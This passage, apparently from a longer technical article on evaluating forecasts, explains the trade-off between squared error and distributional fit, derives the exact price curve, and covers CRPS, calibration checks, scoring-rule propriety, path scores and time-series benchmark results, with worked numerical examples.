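If one model's bias is large enough, the two scores can't rank the models differently. Bias adds the same b² to both scores, and sorting can't remove it. If one model's bias is larger than the other's RMSE, its whole interval lies above the other's and it scores worse on both. For example, a model that runs 10 degrees too warm will have a worse W2 than one with an RMSE of 3 degrees, however realistic the warm model's variability is.

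Swaps also become unimportant when little uncertainty remains and both models use the available information well. With σf = σy = 1 and a correlation of 0.99, MSE and W2² differ by at most 0.02, so only nearly tied models can swap. Swaps can still matter when the outcome is predictable but a model uses the information badly. Model C, which forecast a cooling morning when the temperature rose, has an interval from a W2 of 0 to an RMSE of 6.83, so it swaps with every model that has a smaller RMSE and a W2 above zero.

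MAE and W1 follow the same interval rule, because W1 never exceeds MAE. None of the error scores bounds KS in this way, and KS can rank two models in the opposite order even when RMSE and W2 agree.

### The best spread for squared error

The split of MSE into three parts invites a forecaster to repair each part separately, and in particular to make σf equal to σy. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) derives the same three parts for the Brier score, which is the MSE of probability forecasts for yes-or-no events. It repeats advice from Yates, the psychologist behind the original formula, that forecasters should match the variability of the outcomes while keeping the correlation as high as possible. That is good advice if the correlation can reach 1. If it can't, widening the forecasts reduces the spread part and enlarges the correlation part, which also contains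 σf. Completing the square shows where the balance lies:

MSE = b² + (σf − ρσy)² + σy²(1 − ρ²)

For a given positive correlation ρ, MSE is lowest when σf = ρσy, so that the spread ratio equals the correlation. Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026) prove in *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* that this equality holds for any set of forecasts after multiplying them by the constant that minimizes MSE. The conditional mean already has this spread, so multiplying it by a constant can't lower its MSE. In the town with two kinds of weather charts, the conditional mean's spread ratio and its correlation with the rain are both 0.6.

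A real model can be flatter than that. The neural network in the cloud data has a standard deviation of 5.72, almost exactly ρσy = 5.71. Linear regression has one of 1.71, where ρσy would be 3.56. Roughly doubling the distance of its forecasts from their average would cut its RMSE from 7.00 to 6.76 and improve its distributional fit as well. Model A in the thermometer example is an even clearer case. Its forecasts of 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6 have a correlation of 0.96 with the temperatures but a spread ratio of only 0.24. Quadrupling their distance from 5 gives 1, 1, 5, 5, 9 and 9, which miss by one degree every hour, and RMSE and W2 both fall from 2.65 to 1. Under-dispersion down to ρσy is the price of a low squared error, and anything flatter is a plain fault. (An analyst would have to estimate the multiplier from past cases, not from the outcomes under test.)

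The information available to a forecaster also limits how much the forecast can vary. Wan and colleagues show that no forecast can have a higher correlation with the outcomes than the conditional mean has, so no forecast can vary more than the conditional mean once it is rescaled to minimise squared error. They noticed the effect when general-purpose forecasting models gave nearly flat predictions for the hourly returns of 1,000 US stocks. The flatness largely disappeared when they forecast the same stocks' trading volume in the same setting, because volume is much easier to predict than returns. Training the models only to maximise correlation produced forecasts with more than 20 times the spread of the outcomes, because correlation is the same at any scale.

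### A worked case with normal distributions

Let the outcomes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and σy = 1. The forecaster sees a signal S with the same distribution, and

Y = 0.6S + 0.8e

where e is standard normal noise that she can't see. The correlation between S and Y is 0.6, the conditional mean is 0.6S, and D* is 0.8² = 0.64. She has several ways to turn S into a forecast.

| Forecast | σf | ρ | MSE | W2 | W1 | KS |
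|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Shrunk: 0.6S | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Half-way: 0.8S | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Full spread: S | 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random draw: 0.6S + 0.8e′ | 1 | 0.36 | 1.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For two normal distributions with the same mean, W2 is the difference between their standard deviations, here 1 − 0.6 = 0.40. W1 is that difference times 0.80, the average absolute value of a standard normal variable, which gives 0.32. KS is the largest gap between the two cumulative curves, which occurs at ±0.76. Since 77.6% of the outcomes and 89.7% of the shrunk forecasts lie below 0.76, KS is 0.12. That looks small for forecasts with 40% too little spread, and it confirms that KS detects wrong width poorly.

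The random draw takes a value from the case's own true distribution, with fresh noise e′ in place of the unseen e. Both the draw and the full-spread forecast fit the pool perfectly, but the draw has a much higher MSE because it adds noise unrelated to the outcome, while the full-spread forecast only stretches what the forecaster knows. Random draws are still useful because many draws for the same case show how uncertain that case is. The full-spread rule can't show this, since it would return the same number every time.

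The same ratios hold for the rainy town, where rainfall has a variance of 25 and a standard deviation of 5 mm. The shrunk forecasts of 2 and 8 mm have an MSE of 16 (0.64 × 25) and a W2 of 2 (0.40 × 5). Forecasts with full spread, 10 mm on stormy days and 0 on settled ones, are wrong on a fifth of all days and have an MSE of 20 (0.80 × 25). The KS value does not carry over, and is 0.5 for the shrunk forecasts because the town never gets 2 or 8 mm.

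### The exact price of a better fit

Researchers in image restoration first proved that this kind of conflict is general. A program that sharpens a blurred photograph has to choose among many possible originals, whose average is itself blurry. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) compared two measures of such programs, the average error against the true image and the distance between the distribution of restored images and that of real ones. They proved that tightening the limit on one measure can never improve the best achievable value of the other, whichever error measure is used.

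Their result matters for anyone hoping to avoid this problem by replacing squared error with another error score. They consider a quantity that can only be −1, 0 or 1, measured with normal noise of standard deviation 1. The conditional mean ranges between −1 and 1, and most of the values it takes never occur. Forecasting the most probable value avoids that but can distort the distribution in a different way. If the three values have probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%, the most probable value given the reading is always −1 or 1, so the forecast is never 0, although a fifth of the true values are.

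Blau and Michaeli also show that matching the pooled distribution perfectly never requires more than twice the lowest MSE, D*, or about 1.41 times the lowest RMSE. This is because a random draw from each case's true distribution reproduces the pooled distribution and has an MSE of exactly 2D*. In their comparison of 16 programs that enlarge small images, the most realistic programs had nearly 1.41 times the RMSE of the most accurate ones.

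The ceiling is usually too pessimistic, as the normal example shows with 0.80 against 1.28. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, found the exact price. Let P* be the W2 of the conditional mean. Among all forecasts whose W2 is at most P, the lowest possible MSE is

D(P) = D* + (P* − P)² for P below P*

and simply D* for larger P. The proof that no forecast can do better has three steps.

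1. The MSE of any forecast f is D* plus its average squared distance from the conditional mean m.
2. That average squared distance is at least the squared W2 between the pooled distributions of f and m, because pairing the two case by case is only one of the possible pairings.
3. Moving m's distribution to the outcomes' distribution by way of f's can't be shorter than moving it directly. The direct distance is P*. If f is within P of the outcomes, it must therefore be at least P* − P away from m.

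To show that some forecast reaches this limit, start with the cheapest perfect fit, f₀. It replaces each conditional mean with the outcome of the same rank: the value at the 30th percentile of the conditional means becomes the value at the 30th percentile of the outcomes. By the definition of W2, its average squared distance from m is P*², so its MSE is D* + P*². Then take a weighted average of the two forecasts in every case:

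f = (1 − P/P*) f₀ + (P/P*) m

This forecast lies on the straight line between f₀ and m. Its root mean squared distance from m is P* − P, which gives the MSE in the formula. Its distance from f₀ is P, so its W2 from the outcomes is at most P. In the normal example, f₀ is S and m is 0.6S. Their average is 0.8S, with P = 0.20, and the formula gives an MSE of 0.64 + (0.40 − 0.20)² = 0.68, which matches the table.

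The increase in MSE is the square of the reduction in W2, so the first reductions in W2 raise MSE only slightly. Halving W2 always raises MSE by a quarter as much as a perfect fit does. In the normal example, accepting a 5% higher MSE cuts W2 from 0.40 to 0.22. Green and colleagues looked for trade-offs of this kind in benchmark data. The increase in MSE needed for a perfect fit depends on how predictable the outcomes are. For normal distributions, a perfect fit multiplies the lowest MSE by 2/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the conditional mean and the outcomes. The multiplier is 1.05 at a correlation of 0.9, 1.25 at 0.6 and 1.54 at 0.3. Forecasts on the curve always rank in opposite orders on RMSE and W2, but models above the curve may not, and they have room to improve on both.

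The averaging rule has worked on real images, where nobody knows the true conditional mean. Freirich and colleagues blended the outputs of an accurate image-enlargement program, EDSR, and a realistic one, ESRGAN. The blends came closer to the estimated curve than the 12 programs they had tested. One blend had a slightly higher RMSE (18.15) than the existing program SRGAN (18.09) but a better distributional score. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) uses the same curve and averaging rule.

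Some features of the curve depend on the setting. A deterministic forecast can reach every point on it if the conditional mean varies continuously. If the forecaster's information is the same every day, as in the first storm example, only randomising can produce both wet and dry forecasts, and the coin-tosser's expected MSE of 50 is the lowest that a perfect fit allows. Averaging can also produce impossible values. In the rainy town, the half-way forecasts are 1 and 9 mm, so W2 halves while KS stays at 0.5. *Characterization of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Finite Channels with Arbitrary Metrics* (Freirich, Weinberger and Meir, 2024) covers forecasts that must be one of a finite list of possible outcomes. With W1 as the measure of fit, the curve then consists of straight segments, so the first improvements in fit no longer leave the error almost unchanged.

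### What the forecaster has to know in advance

These results all assume outcomes with finite variance. If the tails are heavy enough, D* and the curve do not exist, and sample estimates of them depend mostly on the few largest values.

D* also depends on the information available. The curve limits all forecasters who have the same information, but not those who have more, as the human forecasters in Oklahoma City presumably did.

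In practice, no one has the true conditional mean, only a model's estimate of it. Freirich and colleagues suggest approximating D* with the MSE of a well-trained model on a large test set. If the model is poor, the resulting curve is too high. Stretching an estimate also stretches its errors. With a correlation of 0.6, the full-spread forecast multiplies every deviation from the average by 1.67, including those caused by chance patterns in the training data.

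The hardest requirement to meet is a stable outcome distribution, because replacing each conditional mean with the outcome of the same rank requires knowing the distribution of future outcomes. Green and colleagues assume a series whose mean and variance stay constant over time, and they leave changing conditions to later work. Suppose the forecaster in the normal example assumes σy = 1, but the next year's outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.7, with the same correlation of 0.6. Her full-spread forecasts have an MSE of 0.65 and a W2 of 0.30. The shrunk forecasts score better on both, with an MSE of 0.35 and a W2 of 0.10.

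## Scoring a full forecast distribution for each case

The trade-off between squared error and distributional fit applies to forecasts that give one number per case. A forecaster can instead give a full distribution for each case and let users extract the numbers they need. These forecasts are harder to score because each distribution can be compared with only one outcome.

### The continuous ranked probability score

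Take the town whose weather charts look either stormy or settled. On a stormy day, the forecast distribution gives 10 mm of rain a probability of 80% and no rain a probability of 20%. Its CDF is 0.2 between 0 and 10 mm and 1 from 10 mm upwards. The outcome has a CDF too, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the amount that fell. The CRPS squares the gap between the two curves at every point and adds up the result:

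CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

The term 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome y is no larger than x, and 0 otherwise. If 10 mm falls, the curves differ by 0.2 over a width of 10 mm, so the CRPS is 0.2² × 10 = 0.4 mm. If the day stays dry, they differ by 0.8 and the CRPS is 0.8² × 10 = 6.4 mm. Lower scores are better. The average score is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 6.4 = 1.6 mm on stormy days, and the same on settled days. A climatological forecast, which gives a 50% chance of rain every day, scores 0.5² × 10 = 2.5 mm whether or not it rains.

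A second formula gives the same number:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two independent random draws from the forecast distribution. The score is the average distance from a draw to the outcome, minus half the average distance between the two draws. On a stormy day with 10 mm of rain, a draw misses by 10 mm a fifth of the time, so the first term is 2. Two draws differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so they are 3.2 mm apart on average. Half of that is 1.6, so the score is again 2 − 1.6 = 0.4. This version suits models that produce a list of simulated values, because it needs no formula for the curve.

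A point forecast f is equivalent to a distribution with all its probability on f. Every draw then equals f, so the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error, |f − y|. The integral form gives the same result, since the two curves differ by exactly 1 between f and y. The CRPS therefore has the units of the outcome, and its average over a set of point forecasts is their MAE. In the town, forecasting 10 mm on stormy days and 0 on settled ones gives an MAE of 2 mm, the lowest any point forecast can reach. The full distribution uses the same information and has an average CRPS of 1.6 mm.

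### Two forecasters with the same pooled distribution

In the earlier normal example, Y = 0.6S + 0.8e and the forecaster sees only S. A climatological forecaster issues the standard normal distribution in every case. An informed forecaster issues a normal distribution with mean 0.6S and standard deviation 0.8, which is the true distribution of Y given S.

Pooling forecast distributions means averaging them across cases. The climatological forecasts average to the standard normal because each one is the standard normal. The informed forecasts do too, because the variance of their means (0.36) and the variance within each forecast (0.64) sum to 1. Both averages therefore match the distribution of the pooled outcomes exactly, and KS, W1 and W2 are all zero.

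If a forecast distribution is normal and correct, the outcome is like another draw from it, so E|X − y| averages the same as E|X − X′|, which is 2σ/√π. CRPS subtracts half of E|X − X′| from E|X − y|, which leaves an average of σ/√π, or 0.564σ. The average CRPS is therefore 0.564 for the climatological forecaster and 0.451 for the informed one.

Pooled forecasts can match the pooled outcomes even when the individual forecast means have the wrong sign. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, describe a "sign-biased" forecaster who sees the true mean in each case but centers the forecast on its negative. The pooled distribution still fits because the true means are symmetric around zero. In the normal example, this forecaster would have a CRPS of 0.865, worse than the 0.798 from forecasting the single number 0 every time.

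### Calibration and sharpness

Gneiting and colleagues separate two qualities of a forecast distribution. Calibration is the statistical agreement between the forecasts and the outcomes. For instance, 80% intervals should contain 80% of the outcomes. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecast distributions are, and it depends only on the forecasts. They advise making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

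A common check on calibration uses the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the forecast's own CDF evaluated at the outcome:

p = F(y)

If the informed forecaster sees S = 1, her distribution has mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.8. An outcome of 1.4 is one standard deviation above the mean, so its PIT value is 0.84. If a forecaster issues the true distributions, the PIT values over many cases spread evenly between 0 and 1. A histogram with too many values near both ends indicates distributions that are too narrow, and a hump in the middle indicates distributions that are too wide.

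Analysts often apply a KS test to the PIT values, measuring the largest gap between their CDF and the straight-line CDF of a uniform distribution. Papers may also call this number "KS", but unlike the pooled KS distance, it compares each outcome with the forecast for the same case. The table gives both numbers for six forecasts of the normal example.

| Forecast | Pooled KS | KS of PIT values | CRPS |
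|---|---|---|---|
| Informed: mean 0.6S, standard deviation 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.451 |
| Overconfident: mean 0.6S, standard deviation 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.488 |
| Climatological: mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.564 |
| Sign-biased: mean −0.6S, standard deviation 0.8 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.865 |
| Single number 0.6S | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.638 |
| Single number S | 0 | 0.50 | 0.714 |

The PIT test detects the sign-biased forecaster, whom the pooled KS test misses. It can't distinguish the informed forecaster from the climatological one, because both are calibrated and differ only in sharpness. The overconfident forecaster fails both KS checks, and only 48% of outcomes fall inside her 80% intervals, but she still has a better CRPS than the climatological forecaster because her forecasts contain information about each case. Proper scoring rules assess calibration and sharpness at the same time (Gneiting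 and Katzfuss, 2014, *Probabilistic Forecasting*). The PIT check is useless for point forecasts because every value is 0 or 1, depending on which side of the forecast the outcome fell.

Flat PIT histograms can also hide errors. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases in which the true distribution was normal with a mean that changed from case to case. Four forecasters had almost perfectly flat histograms, but only one of them issued the true distributions. A climatological forecaster issued the same overall distribution for every case. An "unfocused" forecaster mixed the true distribution half and half with a copy shifted up or down by 1 at random, which made the forecasts too wide but left the PIT values uniform. The last forecaster, based on an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, passed each case at random to one of three assistants. One forecast too high, one too low and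 one too wide, and their errors nearly cancelled out. The CDF of their combined PIT values was never more than 0.0032 from the uniform CDF, whereas a KS test with 10,000 cases rejects uniformity at the 5% level only when the gap exceeds about 0.014.

The PIT check also assumes a continuous distribution. If a forecast gives a dry day a 35% chance, every dry day has a PIT value of 0.35 and no value can fall below that. The usual remedy replaces the value for a dry day with a random number between 0 and 0.35.

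### Propriety, and how a wrong forecast can win

Write s(F, G) for the average penalty when the forecaster issues F and the outcomes follow G. In symbols, a scoring rule is proper if

s(G, G) ≤ s(F, G) for all F and G

A scoring rule is strictly proper if, when outcomes follow a distribution G, every forecast other than G has a worse expected score. If a rule is not proper, a forecaster who knows G can improve her expected score by reporting a different distribution.

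The CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. To see why, fix a value x. The outcome is at or below x with probability G(x), so the indicator in the integral is a quantity that equals 1 with probability G(x) and 0 otherwise. Its average squared distance from F(x) splits into the squared distance from its own average plus its variance, as the MSE did. Doing this at every x gives

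average CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx + ∫ G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx

The forecaster can't change the second integral, and the first is zero only when F and G are the same.

KS and W1 lack this property when the forecast distribution is compared with only a few outcomes. *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models* (Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl, 2013) gives counterexamples in which a single outcome is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and each forecast distribution is compared with a distribution that has all its probability on that outcome.

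| Forecast | Average W1 | Average KS | Average CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 (the truth) | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/6 |
| Always ½ | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0 or 1, each with probability ½ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The W1 distance from a forecast to a single outcome y is E|X − y|, the average absolute error of draws X from the forecast. Averaged over outcomes, it is lowest for a forecast with no spread, even when the true distribution is wide. If outcomes are uniform on [0, 1], the true distribution scores 1/3 on average, while a forecast that puts all its probability on the midpoint scores 1/4. The same happens with any distribution, because the average error of random draws can't be lower than the error of the best single number. The CRPS fixes this by subtracting half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast, which lowers the true distribution's score to 1/6 and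 leaves the midpoint's at 1/4.

KS errs in the opposite direction. If the forecast is uniform, the largest gap is the larger of y and 1 − y, which averages 3/4. If the forecast instead puts half its probability at 0 and half at 1, its CDF is flat at ½ between them, and the largest gap is ½ wherever the outcome falls. So the forecast with the best KS score gives no probability to any value strictly between 0 and 1, where the outcomes lie.

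The problem shrinks as outcomes accumulate, because their distribution approaches the true one. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues repeated the comparison with k outcomes, this time comparing the true distribution with forecasts that put equal probability on evenly spaced points. In their simulations, the wrong forecast scored better than the true distribution on W1 for k up to 25 and on KS for k up to 5. A pooled comparison over thousands of cases is therefore fairly safe. The problem is more likely when an analyst splits the data by town, month or demographic group and averages the distances over small groups. Scoring each case by the average absolute error of a model's samples is the same as using W1 with k = 1, where the problem is worst.

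Reasonable-looking adjustments can introduce similar faults. Dividing the squared error by the forecaster's stated variance measures errors relative to the uncertainty she declared, but she can push that score towards zero by declaring a very large variance. Adding the logarithm of the variance to the penalty makes the score proper again.

For comparing whole distributions, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues recommend the integrated quadratic distance:

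IQ(F, G) = ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx

The integrated squared difference between the forecast and outcome CDFs is the avoidable part of the average CRPS, so it ranks forecasts exactly as the average CRPS does, for any number of outcomes. It is in the units of the outcome, and for two single numbers it equals their absolute difference. For the pooled shrunk forecasts 0.6S, it is 0.028, against a W1 of 0.32, though the two figures are on different scales. The 0.028 is the increase in CRPS, from 0.564 to 0.592, for a forecaster who issues the pooled distribution of those shrunk forecasts as her climatology instead of the distribution of outcomes.

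They used it to compare 15 climate models with two reconstructions of past weather at 154 locations across Europe. Each location had only 30 annual maximum temperatures, for 1961 to 1990, so it mattered how a score behaved in small samples. Three models were about as close to the reconstructions as the reconstructions were to each other. They add that an improper distance may be harmless in hypothesis tests, as opposed to rankings.

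### Matching the number to the error score

Consistency is the equivalent of propriety for point forecasts. Gneiting defines a scoring function, meaning an error score for single numbers, as consistent for a summary of the distribution if reporting that summary minimises the expected score. Squared error is consistent for the mean, as the split of the MSE showed, and absolute error is consistent for the median. Raising a forecast slightly increases the absolute error if the outcome lies below it and reduces the error if the outcome lies above it, so the expected error is lowest when both are equally likely.

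Weighting over-forecasts and under-forecasts unequally makes a quantile other than the median the best forecast. The pinball loss is q times the size of the error when the outcome exceeds the forecast and 1 − q times the size of the error when it falls short. Its best forecast is the value that the outcome stays below with probability q. For example, the 90th percentile of the earlier rain forecast, 7.0 mm, is the best forecast for a user for whom a millimetre of unexpected rain is nine times as bad as a millimetre that fails to arrive. Averaging the pinball loss over all values of q and doubling it gives the CRPS.

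Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset, in which the pessimist beat the statistician on absolute error, also included a fourth forecaster, "Mr. Bayes". He knew what the statistician knew but chose the best number for each score. His average absolute error was 0.86, the lowest of the four. For the absolute percentage error, which 44% of respondents in one business survey used, his best forecast was as close to zero as possible. He forecast 0.0000000001 every day and scored 1.00, while the statistician scored about 258,000. Gneiting concludes that evaluators must either announce the score in advance or tell forecasters which summary of their forecast distribution to report.

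Some summaries of a distribution, such as the variance, have no consistent scoring function. No error score for a single number is always lowest on average when the forecaster reports the true variance, so a point score alone can't elicit spread.

In *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions*, Fissler and Ziegel (2018) point out that consistency justifies a comparison only if one of the two forecasts is correct. Many scoring functions are consistent for the mean, and they can rank two wrong forecasts in different orders. Fissler and Ziegel recommend choosing the score before looking at the data.

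### Do probabilistic models escape the trade-off?

Green and colleagues argue that probabilistic models don't escape the trade-off between MSE and distributional fit, because anyone who uses one must eventually pick a single number from its distribution, and every way of picking falls somewhere on that trade-off. To rule out modelling error, they simulated a noisy chaotic system 1,000 times from each starting point, so that they knew the true distribution. The average of the simulated futures had a low MSE and a poor fit, a single random future had a good fit and a high MSE, and blends of the two fell in between.

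They are right about single numbers, but random draws are an inefficient way to trade MSE for a lower W2. In the normal example, blending the conditional mean with a random draw until W2 falls to 0.20 gives an MSE of 0.92, while the forecast 0.8S has the same W2 and an MSE of 0.68. The practical advantage of sampling is that it needs only the distribution for the case at hand, whereas stretching the forecasts, as 0.8S does, requires knowing the overall distribution of outcomes.

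A model that issues a full distribution for each case needn't trade point accuracy against distributional fit. The informed forecaster can report her mean, 0.6S, for RMSE scoring, and her MSE is 0.64, the lowest possible. Her distributions average to exactly the pooled distribution of outcomes, and her CRPS is 0.451, also the lowest possible for her information. She achieves all three results with the same forecast, so the conflict comes from compressing each distribution into a single number.

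A forecaster can issue the same distribution to be scored by squared error and by the CRPS. Gneiting proves that if a scoring function is consistent for a summary of the distribution, as squared error is for the mean, then scoring that summary gives a proper scoring rule for the whole distribution. She can therefore expect to do no better under either score than by issuing the distribution she believes. She still needs the CRPS because squared error uses only the mean and so gives her no reason to state the spread honestly.

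The conflict returns when a later step requires one number per case, for example when a planner fills gaps in a data set or feeds one simulated year of demand into another program. Most benchmark files also contain only one number per case. For such forecasts, the CRPS equals the absolute error and provides no information about spread. Green and colleagues say it can't be applied to them at all, which isn't strictly true, but their reason for using a pooled measure still holds. When a model does issue distributions, they recommend pairing the pooled measure with proper scoring rules and calibration checks. On five data sets, they compared such models' lowest-MSE forecast with the best-fitting forecast whose MSE was within 5% of the lowest. The better fit came with prediction intervals that were 26% wider (at the median) for exchange rates, but the median width changed by about 1% or less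 on the other four data sets, so a better pooled fit doesn't necessarily mean vaguer forecasts.

Real models can also rank differently on point and probabilistic scores for reasons unrelated to the theorem. *Single-stage joint diffusion of sky images and clear-sky index* (Suwandee and Suwanwimolkul, 2026) forecasts sunlight up to 16 minutes ahead from photographs of the sky, using a model that generates many possible futures. The model had a better CRPS than all twelve rival configurations, but its RMSE was 104.1 watts per square metre, compared with 97.6 for SUNSET, a network that forecasts a single value. Unlike the new model, SUNSET also received recent sunlight measurements. Adding those measurements to the new model lowered its RMSE by 4.8 to 7.1 watts per square metre, about as much as the gap between the two, so the gap is probably due more to the difference in inputs than to forecasting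 a distribution.

The CRPS result also needs caution, because the score favours distributions over single numbers. In the normal example, a climatological forecast that uses no information about the individual case scores better (0.564) than the best possible single number (0.638). It is fairer to compare the distribution's mean with a point forecast on RMSE, or its median on MAE, and to use the CRPS only to compare distributions. The width of the solar model's prediction intervals had a correlation of 0.85 with the size of the coming change in sunlight, which is better evidence that its distributions are useful.

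Suwandee and Suwanwimolkul report their CRPS as a skill score, the proportional improvement over a reference forecast:

skill = 1 − CRPS / CRPS of the reference

Their skill score was 0.34 relative to "smart persistence", which assumes that the current cloudiness will continue. The informed forecaster's skill relative to climatology is 0.20. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, because the reference's score also depends on the outcomes. For yes-or-no events, the advantage from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. Skill scores rank models in the same order as the underlying score when all models are evaluated on the same cases against the same reference.

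### Totals, paths and several variables

A model can forecast the correct distribution for each day without correctly forecasting two days together. Suppose each of the next two days has a 50% chance of 10 mm of rain and is otherwise dry. Three forecasters agree on that but disagree about how the days are linked. One correctly expects the weather to persist, so that both days will be wet or both dry. Another treats the days as independent, and a third expects exactly one wet day.

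| Belief about the two days | CRPS for each day | Chance of more than 15 mm in total | CRPS for the total | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both wet or both dry (the truth) | 2.5 | 50% | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Independent | 2.5 | 25% | 6.25 | 4.3 |
| Exactly one wet | 2.5 | 0% | 10.0 | 6.5 |

The daily scores are identical, but the forecasters would give very different advice about a river that floods at 15 mm.

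The energy score extends the CRPS to several values at once. It replaces the absolute difference with the straight-line distance between points:

ES = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

Here y is the whole observed path (both days' rain), and X and X′ are draws of whole paths. This score is also proper, and it equals the CRPS when each path has one value. The same formula works for several variables on one day, such as rain in two towns on the same river. The score ranks the forecasters in the table correctly, although wrongly assuming independence raises it only from 3.5 to 4.3. When one quantity matters, such as the two-day total, it is more direct to compute its distribution from the paths and score that with the CRPS.

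In *Foundation Model Forecasts*, Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) prove that separate distributions for each time step can't determine the probabilities of events that depend on the whole path. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of exceeding its vibration limit on each of five days. The chance that it does so at least once is 10% if the dangerous days always coincide, 41% if the days are independent, and 50% if no two dangerous days can occur together. The daily forecasts are the same in all three cases. They also don't determine how long a breach will last or when the first one will occur. They do determine the expected total over several days, because averages add up however the days are related, but high percentiles don't add up this way.

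Simulated paths can supply any of the simpler forecasts. One day's values across all the paths form that day's distribution, which gives the mean and median. Building paths from daily distributions requires an assumption about how the days are linked, which the analyst has to estimate from other data. Perez-Diaz and colleagues found that two thirds of the general-purpose time-series models they surveyed produce only single numbers or separate distributions for each step. Amazon's Chronos generated paths, but its successors, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2, produce quantiles for each step, which their developers report are more accurate and much faster to compute.

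Perez-Diaz and colleagues also recommend the variogram score for checking the links between steps. For each pair of steps, it squares the gap between the observed absolute difference and the average absolute difference in the simulated paths. In the two-day example, the observed difference is always 0 mm and the average forecast differences are 0, 5 and 10 mm, so the scores are 0, 25 and 100. The variogram score reacts more strongly to a wrong link than the energy score does. But a forecast 10 mm too high on both days has the same difference between days as a correct one, so the variogram score has to accompany the CRPS for each step.

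## Results on time-series benchmarks

Green and colleagues measured how much the conflict between squared error and distributional fit matters among models that people train in practice, which the theorem does not show. They first used a simulated system where they could calculate the remaining uncertainty, and then nine public data sets.

### A system with measurable uncertainty

The Mackey–Glass equation generates an irregular series in which each new value depends partly on the value 17 steps earlier. Green and colleagues added random noise at every step. Their models forecast the next 200 values from the latest 20. The 1,000 simulated futures from each starting point also measure how much uncertainty remained.

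In the plotted example, the conditional uncertainty gap (the share of the outcomes' variance that no forecaster can predict) was 0.05 at 20 steps ahead, 0.57 at 100 and 0.87 at 200. A perfect conditional mean would therefore have spread ratios of about 0.97, 0.66 and 0.36. At 20 steps, the trained models had similar scores, and those with a low MSE also had a low W1. At 200 steps, they spread out along a Pareto front, the set of models that no other model beats on both scores. The front lengthened steadily as the gap widened.

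Green and colleagues then compared the model with the lowest MSE to its nearest neighbour on the front. In 84.1% of cases, moving to the neighbour cut W1 by a larger percentage than it raised MSE. The exact trade-off curve predicts roughly this result. But the test gives a 1% change in W1 the same weight as a 1% change in MSE, and few users would have reason to assume the two matter equally.

### Nine real data sets

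The nine real data sets cover electricity, traffic, weather, air quality and exchange rates. Green and colleagues took seven series from each and scored every horizon from 1 to 200 separately, for 9 × 7 × 200 = 12,600 comparisons. They deliberately chose simple models: linear regression, a small neural network, decision trees, and normalizing flows, which turn random noise into simulated values.

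Each comparison covered the models whose MSE was within 5% of the lowest. The largest cut in W1 among these models, relative to the model with the lowest MSE, had a median of 17.3%. A case counted as a success if the percentage cut in W1 exceeded the percentage rise in MSE, and the median success rate was 30.6%.

A typical W1 gain of 17.3% and a success rate of about three in ten look inconsistent. The MSE loss can't exceed 5%, so any W1 gain above 5% is a success, and a typical gain that large should produce successes in more than half of the cases. On the Weather data, the median gain was 22.6% but the success rate was only 38.4%. Both figures can be right only if the median leaves out cases in which no near-tied model had a better fit. Over all cases, the median gain on Weather must be 5% or less. The results probably mean that a near-tied model offered a clearly better fit in roughly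 three comparisons out of ten, and that the improvement in those comparisons was often substantial.

In a second experiment, Green and colleagues used Chronos-T5, a version of Amazon's general-purpose forecasting model, without training it on the test series. They built candidates from three model sizes and five temperatures, which set how random the samples are, and used either single samples or averages of several. The forecasts extended only up to 50 steps ahead.

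| Data set | Simple models: median W1 gain | Simple models: success rate | Chronos: median W1 gain | Chronos: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 22.6% | 38.4% | 8% | 48% |
| Exchange rates | 23.3% | 24.4% | 11% | 32% |
| PEMS08 (road traffic) | 27.7% | 13.2% | 8% | 75% |
| Median of all nine | 17.3% | 30.6% | 11% | 75% |

Chronos succeeded more often but usually gained less, probably in part because of the candidate list. Averaging more or fewer samples produces closely spaced compromises between the mean and a single draw, so there is nearly always a nearly tied candidate to pick.

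With a stronger pool that included LSTM, N-BEATS and PatchTST networks, median gains on five data sets ranged from 8.8% to 17.1%, so simple models did not cause the original result either.

### Direct and recursive forecasting

A recursive model is trained to predict one step ahead. To forecast further, it treats each prediction as an observation and predicts the next step from it. A direct model is trained to predict the distant values themselves. The version that Green and colleagues used predicts all 200 values at once.

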